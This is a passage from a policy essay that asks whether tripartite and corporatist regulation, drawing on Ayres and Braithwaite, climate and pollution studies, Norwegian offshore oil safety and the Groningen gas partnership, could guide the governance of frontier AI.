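A little sympathy for the firm can be useful, though. The regulator's gain from being strict with a firm that complies is α(*S* − *R*) + (1 − α)(*T* − *R*), or 1 − 5α, which is negative when α is above 0.2. When α is between 0.2 and 0.4, therefore, the regulator leaves honest firms alone and still punishes cheats. This is why Ayres and Braithwaite think some capture is desirable. With different payoffs, however, as α rises the regulator could stop punishing cheats before it stops being strict with honest firms.

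Agencies usually guard against capture by rotating inspectors, limiting their discretion or overseeing many industries at once, but all of these make cooperation harder. Rotation would be especially damaging in frontier AI, because so few people understand the models well enough to replace one another.

### What a third party changes

Ayres and Braithwaite would instead let the regulator and the firm cooperate while a third party watches them. They call this tripartism, but their three parties are the regulator, the firm and a public interest group. The group would get all the information the regulator has, a seat in the regulator's negotiations with the firm, and the same right to sue or prosecute as the regulator.

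Their simplest example is workplace safety. An elected union representative accompanies the inspector, attends the meeting with management afterwards and receives the report. If the inspector fails to act on a dangerous machine, the representative can pursue the case. When the book appeared, most Australian states had recently adopted versions of this arrangement.

In the game, a regulator that gives equal weight to its own payoff and the firm's (α = 0.5) will ignore evasion. But if a union has a 50 percent chance of discovering the regulator's laxity, and exposure would take more than two points off the regulator's own payoff, the regulator does better by enforcing the rules. The union can also act against the firm directly. When the regulator is lax, evasion earns the firm one point more than compliance, so a 50 percent chance of a fine above two points is enough to deter it.

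All of this depends on whether the third party can use its powers. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that the arrangement will fail if the weaker party has no power base and no information base, and they want the state to pay for technical advisers. They also want groups to compete for the seat and members to be able to vote out their representatives. They designed the scheme mainly for enforcing existing rules, and say that writing new ones would need wider participation. They also say their case is purely theoretical.

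The Social and Economic Council, by contrast, gives unions a say in advice about future policy, but no right to inspect a regulator's files on a particular AI company or to take that company to court. A Dutch government that wanted these rights as a protection against capture would have to legislate for them, because more consultation with unions would not create them.

Full access to information is also harder to defend for frontier AI than for factory machinery. Ayres and Braithwaite want every member of the group to have it, so that members can tell if their leaders have sold out. But a test of whether a model can help build a weapon might produce results that help somebody build one. A few union experts with security clearance could read the results, but ordinary members would then have to trust those experts, which brings back much of the problem that full access was meant to solve.

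### Who watches the third party?

*Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the subtle influence of interest groups, and that giving these groups regulatory powers is therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that firms can capture public interest groups, but they rely on competition to limit the damage, since a rival group or candidate can expose leaders who have become too friendly with the firm.

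Competition between candidates doesn't help much if they all have the same conflict of interest. A union representative who stops a dangerous machine protects the members who use it. But if the representative delays a new AI model, members may lose their bonuses or even their jobs while nearly all the benefit goes to strangers, so they could reasonably vote the representative out. The state can have a similar conflict, as the Dutch state did when it shared in the profits from Groningen's gas.

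Unions outside the AI industry would have less reason to protect its profits, but they have interests of their own. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that teachers, lawyers, health workers and others whose livelihoods AI threatens could try to sway a regulator. Such a group might strongly oppose a model that replaced its members and ignore a more dangerous one that took nobody's job, which would do little to prevent catastrophe.

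A better third party might come from the employers' side. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car rental firms could defend the quality of cars, because they buy so many. Banks and electricity companies could do the same for AI, since someone might misuse a model to shut down their systems. They can afford experts, and they already belong to employers' federations. But they too would consider only their own losses, and companies that depended on an AI company's products might hesitate to sue it.

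### The threat of legislation

A third party can help enforce rules, but companies must first accept adequate ones. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf described negotiators as working in the "shadow of hierarchy" when the state can impose a decision if they fail to agree. Adrienne Héritier applied the idea to European industries that regulate themselves to avoid legislation. Swedish employers and unions had a similar motive when they negotiated at Saltsjöbaden.

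Suppose a law would cost a company €1 billion, and the company sees a 40 percent chance that parliament will pass it if talks fail. Rejecting a deal then has an expected cost of €400 million, so the company should accept negotiated rules that cost less than that. If the chance falls to 5 percent, it should accept only rules that cost less than €50 million. Lobbying that halves the chance from 40 to 20 percent could therefore save the company up to €200 million, even if parliament never votes.

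Corporatist bargaining is less of an alternative to state power than it may seem, because it relies on the government's threat to legislate. A government that doesn't understand frontier AI well enough to write a law will struggle to threaten one. It also can't threaten a company with losses greater than the value of staying in the country. If the Dutch market is worth €300 million to a developer, a Dutch law that would cost it €1 billion will make it leave, so negotiators can use the threat to extract concessions worth at most €300 million. The European Union can threaten much larger losses, which is one reason its negotiated code of practice for AI has better prospects than a purely Dutch one.

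The threat also has to remain credible after the agreement is made. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend that regulators start with persuasion and move to harsher penalties if a firm doesn't cooperate, with the loss of its licence as the last resort. They expect regulators who can impose severe penalties to need them less often. But a company will keep taking costly precautions only while it believes that the state would still act. After ten years without a disaster, and with new ministers in office, it may reasonably doubt that.

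## Do corporatist countries handle long-term risks better?

On average, corporatist countries have reduced pollution more than other rich democracies and have adopted stricter climate policies. Researchers disagree about how much of this difference is due to corporatism. Their comparisons cover pollution, energy prices and workplace safety, where there is plenty to measure, but none covers catastrophes.

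### Pollution

Much of the case for corporatism rests on the work of political scientist Lyle Scruggs. His *Institutions and Environmental Performance in Seventeen Western Democracies* (1999) compared countries' environmental records since the early 1970s. Corporatist countries did much better than countries with ordinary lobbying, even after he adjusted for income and the importance of manufacturing. Whether a country's political system relied on consensus made little difference.

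In *Sustaining Abundance* (2003), Scruggs used six measures: emissions of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, household waste, fertiliser use, glass recycling, and the share of people whose sewage is treated at a plant. Countries that did well on one measure tended to do well on the others, so their success probably wasn't due to an accident such as starting with unusually dirty power stations.

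Factory owners have more reason to fight a pollution rule than each resident has to defend it, which is the imbalance that Stigler described. Scruggs argues that corporatist negotiations can reduce the owners' resistance by letting a government credibly promise to compensate them. He also borrows Olson's point that encompassing organisations include many of the winners as well as the losers. But he acknowledges the opposing argument that ordinary lobbying lets a new group raise a new problem without a recognised seat in negotiations, and that a government with fewer ties to industry may be readier to impose costs on it.

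Other features of these countries might explain their records. Scruggs found that richer countries did better, up to an income somewhat below the American level, and that small, crowded countries did better than large, sparsely populated ones. The Netherlands and Denmark are rich, small and crowded, so they might have done well without any negotiation. Sweden's record is harder to explain this way, because the country is large and sparsely populated but still came near the top.

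The ranking depends partly on what researchers measure. Scruggs measured improvement and put Germany first and Ireland last. Edeltraut Roller measured levels of pollution and ranked Portugal second for 1974 to 1995. In *The Three Worlds of Environmental Politics*, Jahn (2013) thinks Portugal did so well because Roller left out change over time. He also notes the limits of a 1995 study by Markus Crepaz, which reached a conclusion similar to Scruggs's about air pollution. Crepaz examined each pollutant separately and at only two points in time.

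Studies that followed countries for longer have been less favourable to corporatism. Neumayer (2003), in *Are left-wing party strength and corporatism good for the environment?*, found that corporatism had no consistent effect on air pollution in up to 21 countries over the 1980s and 1990s. Pollution was lower where green and similar parties were stronger in parliament. Jahn's *The Agenda Setting Power Model in Comparative Politics*, which covers 1980 to 2012, also reports that parties' environmental positions had an independent effect.

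The most recent of these comparisons, *Varieties of capitalism and environmental performance* (Jordán, 2025), uses the ecological footprint, which is the area of land and water needed to supply what a population consumes and absorb its waste, wherever that area lies. Between 1961 and 2015, a 1 percent rise in consumption and investment was associated with a 0.07 percent rise in the footprint of the Nordic countries, compared with 0.32 percent in English-speaking countries and 0.42 percent in continental ones such as Germany, Austria and the Netherlands.

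The Nordic lead is large, but the continental countries are corporatist too, and they did no better than the English-speaking ones. Jordán tested possible causes on data from 1981 onwards and found an effect from spending on health, families and other benefits that don't depend on a person's work record, but no detectable effect from an index of corporatism. Jordán suggests that people with a secure safety net are less afraid of costly environmental rules. Corporatism might still have helped indirectly if strong unions won those benefits, but then a country that copied only the corporatist negotiations would gain little.

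Jordán also reports that Jahn later found corporatism was associated with worse environmental performance up to the 1980s and better performance afterwards. This conflicts with Scruggs's result for the earlier period. If Jahn is right, corporatist negotiation may handle a new concern badly until employers and unions share it, which would be a bad sign for managing AI risk.

### Climate policy

The strongest recent evidence for corporatism concerns climate policy. *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking* (Finnegan, 2019) estimated how much government policy raised the price of carbon-based energy above the world market price in 18 rich democracies between 1995 and 2009. The average increase was $655 per tonne of oil equivalent in Denmark and $13 in France. In Australia, Canada and the United States, policy lowered the price.

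Finnegan compared these figures with a 0-to-2 score for concertation, the routine involvement of employers and unions in government policymaking. The table shows the estimated price increase associated with one extra point, in dollars per tonne of oil equivalent.

| Who pays | Comparing countries | Comparing years within a country |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, on average | $141 | $46 |
| Consumers | $264 | $74 |
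| Industry | $25 | $20 |

The comparison within countries is more convincing, because a country's geography and culture hardly change from year to year. But its estimate for the whole economy is only a third as large, and it depends on nine countries, because the concertation score never changed in the other nine, including Denmark and the Netherlands. The two estimates for industry are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

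Prices are also an imperfect measure of climate policy. They include taxes that governments adopted to raise revenue and leave out voluntary agreements with industry, which are common in the Netherlands and Denmark. They don't measure how much emissions fell, either.

Finnegan explains the pattern as an exchange in which industry gets exemptions or refunds and doesn't campaign against the policy. The government can then charge voters more without a public fight. Proportional elections seem to help because they usually produce coalitions, which make it harder for voters to decide which party to punish. Policies that industry has accepted should also last longer. Australia adopted a carbon price in 2011 without such a bargain, and a new government repealed it three years later. *Institutions and Climate Change* (Campos, Ginefra and colleagues, 2026), a review of research across several disciplines,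 also considers how institutions make climate policies durable.

These results are a check on the earlier worked example, in which national negotiators ignored harm abroad. Denmark has less than 1 percent of the world economy and would receive only a tiny part of the benefit from its own emission cuts, yet it had the highest energy prices in the sample. People in a small country can evidently accept costs for a benefit that goes mostly to other countries. But consumers paid most of those costs, and Danish industry paid about $1,000 less per tonne of oil equivalent than consumers did. The organisations in the negotiations may have been willing to accept the costs partly because other people would pay them.

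### Who gets protected

The political scientist Matto Mildenberger thinks this protection of industry is the main effect of corporatism on climate policy. His best example is Norway, which introduced a carbon tax in 1991. The policy website SDG16+ reports that almost thirty years later the rate was among the highest in the world. But Mildenberger finds in *Carbon Captured* that Norway systematically shielded politically connected industrial polluters from the costs of climate policy, beginning with that tax.

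He explains this by what he calls double representation. Workers in a polluting industry fear for their jobs, and their unions have allies in the main left-wing party. The owners fear higher costs, and their business associations have allies in the main right-wing party. An election can therefore change the government without removing the industry's influence. Corporatism gives the industry a second advantage, because the same unions and associations can negotiate over a policy before parliament sees it. Anyone who wants to tax the industry heavily has to overcome opposition from both unions and employers.

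A crisis may make this worse. Bang, Hovi and colleagues use Mildenberger's theory to explain why Norway, despite its ambitious climate commitments, gave its oil and gas industry exceptionally generous support during the Covid-19 pandemic. They argue that urgency and economic uncertainty strengthened carbon-intensive industries. If so, the faster procedures that corporatist countries use in emergencies might help a threatened industry more than the public.

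Finnegan replies that Mildenberger judges climate policy too much by what producers pay. A government that exempts industry can still have a strict policy if it charges consumers enough, and can raise industry's share later. Sweden, for instance, charged industry a lower carbon tax than households for many years, but made the rates equal in 2018. This answer is reasonable for Sweden, but Finnegan's 18 countries do not include Norway, so we can't tell from his figures whether it also holds there.

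The two accounts may apply to different countries. Edenhofer argues in *Is corporatism clean or dirty?* that corporatism weakens climate policy where carbon-intensive industry is a large part of the economy, and strengthens it where green parties compete seriously for votes. If so, Norway would be close to the worst case because of its oil and gas.

By this reasoning, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries should find frontier AI easier to regulate than Norway finds oil, because few of their workers make a living from training the most capable models. That could change if a country attracted a large developer, or if its unions came to depend on jobs building and running data centres. Double representation would also be stronger in a country that already had a large AI industry, and that country's decisions would matter more.

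### Workplace safety

*Regulating America, Regulating Sweden* (Kelman, 1981) compares the agencies that write and enforce workplace safety rules in Sweden, where the rules were negotiated with employers, and the United States, where regulators imposed them. The two countries' rules were similarly protective. We would not expect this if Swedish employers had used their place in the negotiations to weaken the rules, or if American regulators had been stricter because they kept companies at a distance.

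The two countries differed mainly in how the agencies made the rules and how employers responded. American officials held formal hearings, at which companies and unions argued through lawyers, and the losers often went to court. Swedish officials worked out the rules with employers and unions, and lawsuits were rare. American inspectors were also much quicker to impose fines, but Swedish employers seem to have obeyed the rules at least as well as American ones.

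*Occupational Health and Safety* (Kleinman, 1984) suggests why. The Swedish law set general duties and left the details to collective bargaining. Swedish employers had more freedom than American ones to choose how to meet a standard, but they needed the agreement of the workplace's safety committee or delegates. Workers who had helped choose a precaution could also see whether the company was taking it.

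Kelman's comparison suggests that negotiating rules for frontier AI need not make them weak and may improve compliance. But it covers only two countries, which differ in many other ways. The people in danger also took part in the negotiations, whereas most potential victims of an AI disaster would not. Staff at an AI laboratory could still do some of what the safety delegates did, if they had the right to see test results and object to a release.

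### From pollution to rare disasters

Studies of this kind would probably miss even a large effect of corporatism on rare disasters. Suppose researchers follow ten corporatist countries and ten others for 50 years, and corporatism halves each country's yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. There is then a 47 percent chance that none of the 20 countries has a disaster. If exactly one disaster happens, there is a one-in-three chance that it strikes a corporatist country and makes corporatism look dangerous. Evidence of how people handled warnings, such as the long record of Norwegian offshore oil, is therefore more informative than a count of disasters.

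Jahn leaves disasters out of his index of environmental performance because he wants to measure the effect of politics on "regular environmental performance", though he accepts that disasters often happen because politicians have failed to regulate effectively. One of his 14 indicators, nuclear waste, concerns a long-lived hazard, but about 83 percent of its variation is unrelated to the common factors behind the index. This is weak evidence about how carefully countries manage their waste, because the amount they have depends heavily on whether they use nuclear power. But it gives no reason to assume that countries with good recycling rates also handle such hazards well.

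Negotiators also get much better feedback about everyday harm. For example, *Evaluating Work* (Klaff, 2004), which compares safety enforcement in the United States, Canada and Sweden, can begin with a count of 6,000 worker deaths.

Copying the climate bargain for frontier AI would be dangerous. Climate damage depends on total emissions, so a government can exempt a steelworks and make up the difference by cutting emissions from cars and heating. But if a few companies create most of the catastrophic risk from AI, stricter rules for everyone else could not make up for exempting them. A government could still compensate these companies in other ways, such as paying for safety tests or part of the cost of a delay, provided that they had to meet the same safety standard.

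Finnegan hopes governments can start with gentle rules and tighten them later, but that also takes time. Swedish industry kept its lower carbon tax rate from the early 1990s until 2018. An AI company could release many generations of models before a similar concession expired.

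## How well has tripartite regulation kept Norwegian offshore oil safe?

Norwegian offshore oil is the closest test of how well tripartite governance prevents major accidents. A fire or blowout can kill everyone on a platform, and companies, unions and the state have managed that danger together since the mid-1980s. Norway has not had another platform disaster since. But its national auditors found several cases in which the safety regulator trusted companies to correct serious dangers without checking that they had.

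### The Kielland disaster

On 27 March 1980 the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating platform that housed workers on the Ekofisk oilfield, lost one of its five legs in rough seas. It capsized within 20 minutes, killing 123 of the 212 people on board. Norway's Office of the Auditor General (2021) re-examined the case at parliament's request.

A commission of inquiry, with members from industry and the trade unions, had traced the accident to a poor weld. The builders had used it to attach a small holder for a hydrophone, an underwater microphone, to a brace that supported the leg. Cracks spread from the weld into the brace, which eventually broke. The commission found paint inside the cracks in the weld, so those cracks must have dated from the platform's construction. French experts blamed a later collision, but nobody found evidence of one.

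The commission never fully examined who was liable. The authorities also gave a role in the inquiry to Det Norske Veritas, a certification body that had been partly responsible for inspecting the platform. The Office of the Auditor General criticised this choice and reported that 82 percent of the survivors had little or no trust in the inquiry. An inquiry into an AI accident could easily have the same conflict of interest, because the few people able to investigate a failed model may include those who approved it.

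Havtil, the Norwegian offshore safety regulator, says that the system at the time used detailed rules and official inspections, and that companies did no more than satisfy the inspectors. In 1985 Norway replaced it with one that makes companies responsible for their own safety and relies on cooperation between employers, unions and government. Most of the Working Environment Act, which gives Norwegian workers their safety rights, had applied offshore since 1977, so the disaster did not prompt every reform.

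### How the system works

Most of the rules state what a company must achieve. For example, a floating hotel for workers must be able to lose two of its anchor lines without serious consequences. Companies choose how to meet these requirements, often by following a recognised industry standard.

Havtil, formerly the Petroleum Safety Authority, mainly audits companies' safety management systems. It also inspects some equipment directly, and companies need its consent before they start using a platform. Havtil can order a company to correct a breach, fine it or halt its operations, but it rarely goes beyond persuasion and orders. The Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs' *Follow-up of the HSE regime*, part of a 2018 policy paper on health, safety and environment (HSE), argues that this restraint keeps responsibility with the companies and lets Havtil send a stronger signal when trust fails.

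Unions and employers' organisations meet the authorities in two standing bodies, neither of which can give orders to companies. The Safety Forum discusses the industry's main dangers, and the Regulatory Forum discusses the rules.

The Safety Forum also helps guide a yearly study of risk, known by its Norwegian initials RNNP. The study began around 2000, after a major reorganisation of the industry left the parties uncertain about the effects on safety. Vinnem (2025), in *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas*, explains that oil companies and rig owners submit data on injuries, warning signs of major accidents, maintenance and tests of safety equipment. Havtil checks the incident data against its own records, and a group that includes unions and employers advises on the method. The study also includes a survey of workers every second year.

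This arrangement partly solves the problem of bargaining over the probability of a disaster. The parties do not have to agree on that probability because they have agreed in advance which events to count and can see whether the numbers rise or fall. Parties negotiating over frontier AI could do the same if developers had to report near misses in a common format, but they would need enough comparable incidents to reveal a trend.

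Workers also elect safety delegates, who may halt work under the Working Environment Act if it poses an immediate danger to life or health and there is no other way to avert the danger at once. The work stops until the regulator decides whether it may continue, and the delegate is not liable for the company's losses. Delegates used this power in July 2026 to stop the use of the AW189 helicopter, and Havtil later lifted the halt (Stangeland, 2026, *Verneombudene stoppet AW189*).

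The right to halt work protects workers while the regulator decides, and a company cannot delay a halt by disputing it. But the right suits visible, immediate dangers better than a hidden crack or a slow decline in maintenance. A similar right for staff at an AI laboratory might stop a reckless experiment. It would be harder to use against a model whose danger might appear only months after release, so the law would need a broader test than immediate danger.

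### The record since 1985

The number of near misses that could have led to a major accident peaked at 120 in 2002. Havtil (2026) counted 32 in 2025, the same as in 2024, and the level has been stable since 2013. The 2025 incidents included 15 in which a crew had trouble controlling a well, six cases of damage to structures or anchoring systems, and five gas or oil leaks, none of which ignited.

Havtil also weights each near miss by the number of people it could have killed, and adjusts the total for hours worked. This major accident indicator has fallen since 2005, although it has levelled off in recent years. It varies a lot from year to year because a single very serious incident can dominate it, so Havtil relies more on a three-year average.

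Under-reporting could exaggerate the improvement. In Energidepartementet's *Sikkerhet og arbeidsmiljø i havindustriene på norsk sokkel* (2026), a report on offshore safety that employers, unions and officials wrote for Norway's energy ministry, the unions warn that bonuses tied to performance targets contribute to under-reporting. But a large gas leak is difficult to hide on a crowded platform, so under-reporting probably doesn't explain a fall of almost three-quarters.

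Havtil reports no major accident on an offshore installation since 1990, while the Auditor General reports none since 1985. This may be because Havtil counts some accidents as major even if they exposed only a few people. The West Vanguard drilling rig had a fatal gas blowout in 1985. For the next 30 years, none of the main hazards that RNNP tracks caused a fatal accident on a platform. In 2015, a wave smashed windows in the living quarters of the COSL Innovator rig, killing one person and injuring four.

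These figures understate the risk to platform workers because they leave out helicopter flights to and from the platforms, which account for a large share of that risk. Helicopters crashed fatally at Norne in 1997 and at Turøy in 2016, where 13 people died. A rescue helicopter also crashed during a training flight off Sotra in 2024, killing one person.

The platforms have also come close to disaster. In May 2010, a few weeks after the Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico, the state oil company Statoil (now Equinor) evacuated its Gullfaks C platform because of well problems. Havtil found serious failings in Statoil's planning of the drilling and concluded that "only chance" had prevented a blowout or explosion. newsinenglish.no's *Statoil narrowly avoided a blowout* reports that workers and their unions had complained about safety on the platform for months. Statoil accepted that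 the incident could have become a major accident but insisted that its safety standards were high.

No offshore worker died in an accident in 2025, although a worker died at the onshore plant at Mongstad. The most serious near miss happened on the Deepsea Bollsta drilling rig, where the crew temporarily lost control of a well. Havtil also reports that the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed platforms nearly doubled in a year. More than 40 percent of the workers who answered its survey thought poor maintenance had made their workplace less safe.

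Poor maintenance is especially dangerous because it can weaken several safeguards at once. Suppose a gas leak becomes a disaster only if three safeguards fail, and each fails 1 percent of the time. One leak in a million would become a disaster if the safeguards failed independently, but as many as one in 100 could if the same neglect made them fail together. Tests in 2025 found that several types of safety valve, including those that release pressure and those that spray water on a fire, failed more often than the industry's own standards allow.

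### What 40 years without a disaster can prove

Forty years without a major platform accident sounds like strong evidence that the system works. It is compatible with a surprisingly high risk.

If disasters happen independently at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance of having none in *n* years is *e* to the power of −*rn*, which is about 5 percent when *rn* equals 3. This gives statisticians their rule of three, which says that after *n* years without a disaster, we can be 95 percent confident that the yearly rate is below 3/*n*. For 40 years, the limit is 7.5 percent, or about one disaster every 13 years. Counting from 1990 instead gives 35 years and a limit of 8.6 percent.

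The true rate is probably lower than that, but the record says little about how much lower.

| If the average rate were | Chance of no disaster in 40 years |
|---|---|
| One every 10 years | 2% |
| One every 20 years | 14% |
| One every 40 years | 37% |
| One every 100 years | 67% |
| One every 1,000 years | 96% |

The record is strong evidence that the system does not produce a disaster every decade, but it barely helps distinguish one disaster a century from one every thousand years. Norway would need 3,000 years without a disaster to be equally confident that the yearly risk was below 1 in 1,000. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, which would be even less realistic for AI than for ageing oil platforms.

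Near misses are more informative because there are so many of them. If a constant fraction of them became disasters, the fall from 120 to 32 would have reduced the risk by 73 percent. But nobody knows that fraction, so the fall is better evidence that the risk has decreased than that it is now low enough. We can also judge the system by what happened when people found a danger before it had killed anyone.

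### The 2019 audit

The Office of the Auditor General (2019) examined how Havtil, the safety regulator, supervised the industry from 2013 to 2017, with detailed studies of four installations. It found that Havtil generally responded well to accidents and to workers' warnings. But in the cases it studied, Havtil's routine supervision had little effect on how companies managed safety.

The worst failure concerned Goliat, an oil platform in the Barents Sea that the Italian company Eni operated. From 2012 onwards Havtil repeatedly found safety breaches there, including poor control of equipment that could ignite leaking gas. Havtil nevertheless allowed Eni to start using the platform in January 2016, on certain conditions, and did not check that Eni had met them. Equinor, a part-owner of Goliat, had written a critical report on whether the platform was ready, but Havtil did not ask to see it.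 Eni said it had corrected the serious breaches when it had not. Havtil halted production only in autumn 2017, after someone reported a concern about the electrical system.

Equinor failed to learn from earlier incidents. It had five serious ones between 2004 and 2016, with many of the same underlying causes. After the Gullfaks C incident in 2010, another in 2012 and the one on the Songa Endurance drilling rig in 2016, Havtil ordered Equinor to find out why its earlier improvements had not worked. Equinor's own investigation of the last incident found that financial concerns had taken priority over safety.

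Havtil also knew that the Mongstad plant had a history of gas leaks and a large maintenance backlog. When it audited maintenance there in 2016, it reviewed the management system but did not inspect the equipment. Breaches of the rules contributed to a serious gas leak at the plant later that year. Equinor's own investigation showed that the company had known more about the problems than it had told Havtil. An audit of an AI company could fail in the same way if it relied on the company's written safety policy.

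During these five years, Havtil halted operations only once and never imposed a fine, so it seldom went beyond the first steps of the escalation that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. A company that expects only another order has a financial reason to delay an expensive repair. The ministry could not easily notice this problem, because it judged Havtil's effectiveness largely by what the companies said at annual meetings.

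The auditors called the findings "serious", the second-highest of their four grades of criticism. The labour minister objected that the four cases were unusually difficult and did not represent the regulator's work. The auditors agreed that they had picked installations needing special attention, but replied that Havtil had also followed these more closely than usual. The four hand-picked cases show that a company could ignore Havtil for years even when Havtil was paying attention, but they can't show how common such failures were.

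Havtil's director, Anne Myhrvold, accepted that the agency might in some cases have failed to use its powers when it should have. She promised more checks and a more deliberate use of orders and shutdowns, according to Havtil, but defended the system's reliance on trust.

The unions largely agreed with the auditors. Havtil's *Unions react to audit* quotes five union leaders. Hilde-Marit Rysst of the energy workers' union, among the most critical, said companies readily made promises to the regulator but did not always keep them. Jorunn Birkeland, who represented engineers on the Safety Forum, said the findings matched what her union had already been saying. Frode Alfheim, who led another energy union, thought Havtil had already become firmer. None of the five called for an end to the tripartite system, although Havtil chose which of their remarks to publish.

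Birkeland's comment raises the question of why the unions' warnings had not been enough. In a 2017 working group with employers and officials, the unions had questioned Havtil's authority, especially where it kept finding the same problems. The government's 2018 policy paper then suggested that Havtil might need to use its sanctions more clearly. So the tripartite process passed on the warning before the auditors published anything, but by then Goliat had been operating for two years. The auditors, who had no seat in the forums, added detailed evidence and made the government answer to parliament.

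After the audit, the ministry instructed Havtil to use severe sanctions more often where necessary and to check that companies had corrected their breaches. It also gave Havtil an extra 10 million kroner for cybersecurity. An outside evaluation in 2023 found that Havtil had changed its methods and that the changes had affected the industry. The Auditor General closed the case the same year.

The unions are less satisfied. In the 2026 report for Energidepartementet, they complain that Havtil still finds the same breaches at the same companies but uses nothing stronger than an order. They also accuse employers' organisations of bypassing the tripartite forums by going directly to the ministry. Even so, the majority view in the report was that offshore safety was stable and high.

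The group also disagreed about who should investigate accidents. Since 2010 an agreement has allowed the government to have Norway's independent accident investigation board examine offshore accidents, but the government has never used it. The shipowners' association and one of the union federations want the board to have this role permanently. They point out that Havtil writes rules, approves installations and supervises them, so an investigation may have to judge Havtil's own decisions. The objection to involving Det Norske Veritas in the Kielland inquiry was much the same.

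### What kept the platforms safe?

Cooperation alone can't explain the improvement, because near misses rose between 1996 and 2000, more than a decade after the tripartite system began. They started to fall after 2002, when the parties had shared data and the authorities were pressing the industry to act. The Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs' *Risk, development and follow-up* describes how this pressure led companies to start a joint project on gas and oil leaks in 2003. Leaks fell for five years and then rose again, and the industry began another project in 2011. The timing suggests that joint work helps as long as somebody keeps demanding results, though changes in technology may also have contributed.

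The state's legal powers probably made that pressure more effective, even though Havtil seldom used them. Oil companies need a state licence to operate, and in 2011 Norway tightened its licensing criteria in response to Deepwater Horizon. An oil company also cannot move an oilfield to another country if it dislikes the rules, whereas an AI developer can leave a small market.

State ownership is a weaker explanation. Equinor, which was responsible for more than 70 percent of Norwegian oil and gas activity, was central to three of the four cases in the audit. This is about what we would expect if it were no better or worse than other companies, but the auditors did not choose the cases at random. Gullfaks C and the Songa Endurance at least show that a largely state-owned company can repeat dangerous mistakes.

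The memory of Kielland may have mattered more, because it gave everyone a reason to accept the reforms of 1985. That memory is fading, since a worker who was 25 in 1980 is now about 71. But Norway has also made improvements without a disaster. It extended workers' safety rights offshore three years before Kielland, and the parties created RNNP because they were worried about a reorganisation. Governments could set up shared reporting of AI incidents for similar reasons, before a catastrophe.

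Comparisons with other countries don't show which of these causes mattered most. Energidepartementet cites a 2014 study of Norway, Britain, the United States and Australia, which found that the countries' systems couldn't be ranked reliably because each was so closely tied to its country's technology, politics and history. Some indicators suggested that the United States did slightly worse than Norway and Britain.

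Offshore workers also had an unusually strong reason to make the system work, because an explosion would kill them first. They reported many of the dangers that managers had missed or tolerated, including at Goliat and Gullfaks C. AI laboratory staff have no special stake in preventing a disaster.

Workers need to feel safe enough to speak up, even when they are in danger themselves. In 2026 Havtil investigated chemical exposure at Equinor's gas plant in Hammerfest after several people raised the alarm. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Havtilsynet om Melkøya-gransking* reports that exposure levels were fairly low, but that Havtil heard accounts of a culture of fear and a lack of trust in management.

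## Why did the Dutch gas partnership ignore earthquake risk in Groningen?

For 60 years the Dutch state extracted gas in Groningen province in partnership with Shell and ExxonMobil. In January 2013 the mining regulator warned that the resulting earthquakes could become strong enough to injure people, and advised the government to cut production. The partners instead extracted more gas in 2013 than in the years before. Neither residents nor unions were represented in the partnership, whereas Norway's offshore workers helped run the system that protected them. Groningen is therefore evidence about a closed bargain between industry and the state, not about full corporatism.

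### The gasgebouw

In 1959, prospectors found what was then one of the largest gas fields in the world near the village of Slochteren. The state and the oil companies agreed in 1963 how to extract the gas, sell it and divide the revenue, an arrangement later called the gasgebouw, or "gas structure". The Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen found in *Groningers before Gas* (2023) that maximising the value of the gas was the only aim the partners ever wrote into their agreements.

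| Part of the gasgebouw | Task | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| NAM | Extracted the gas | Owned by Shell and ExxonMobil |
| Management board of the partnership | Oversaw extraction | Shell, ExxonMobil and the state company EBN; a senior official attended without a vote |
| GasTerra's supervisory board | Oversaw sales | Shell, ExxonMobil, EBN and the Ministry of Economic Affairs |

Largely the same people sat on both boards. They usually had dinner together the evening before a meeting and removed anything they could not agree on from the next day's agenda. The province and its municipalities had only the right to be consulted.

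The companies had asked for the 1963 agreement to be kept secret, because other countries might have demanded as large a share of their own gas if they had known what the Dutch state received. The agreement became public only in 2018, after a Groningen resident found it in the National Archives.

The Ministry of Economic Affairs was responsible for gas revenue, energy supply and the safety of people living above the field. Until 2017, NAM helped write the minister's answers to parliamentary questions. When the ministry interviewed its intended head of the mining regulator in 2014, a representative of the oil companies' trade association was in the room. This comes close to what Carpenter and Moss call cultural capture, except that the officials also had an open financial interest.

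That interest was very large. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Interests of the people of Groningen structurally ignored during gas extraction* (2023) puts the state's revenue from the field at €363 billion and the profits of Shell and ExxonMobil at €66 billion. In 1985, gas revenue equaled 5 percent of the Dutch economy.

### How an estimate became a ceiling

An earthquake near Assen in 1986 surprised the experts, because the area has no natural earthquakes. A local geographer, Meent van der Sluis, blamed gas extraction, and a NAM spokesman dismissed the idea as a fairy tale. A committee that included NAM and the regulator did not confirm the connection until 1993. It expected no earthquake above magnitude 3.3 and only slight damage.

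The national meteorological institute, KNMI, later raised the expected maximum magnitude to 3.8 and then, in 2004, to 3.9. The 2004 figure came from a probability distribution that gave a 16 percent chance that the strongest earthquake would exceed 3.9. Yet for eight years the companies and the ministry treated 3.9 as a physical limit, and KNMI did not correct them. NAM's director at the time, Bart van de Leemput, testified that he had read the figure as "a solid upper limit".

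The members of the gasgebouw, the Dutch gas partnership, all accepted the same earthquake estimate, so they didn't have to argue about the risk. The same could happen in negotiations over frontier AI if the parties settled on a single probability of disaster and then forgot how uncertain it was.

### From Huizinge to the minister's decision

On 16 August 2012 a magnitude 3.6 earthquake, the strongest the Groningen gas field had produced, struck near the village of Huizinge. Because earthquakes caused by gas extraction start only about three kilometres down, it shook the ground as hard as the natural magnitude 5.8 earthquake at Roermond in 1992.

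*Deelrapport 3* of the Parlementaire enquête aardgaswinning in Groningen describes the following months in detail. At a residents' meeting in September, somebody asked who was looking after their safety. Hans Roest, an inspector at the regulator, State Supervision of Mines (SodM), told his colleagues that this was plainly SodM's job.

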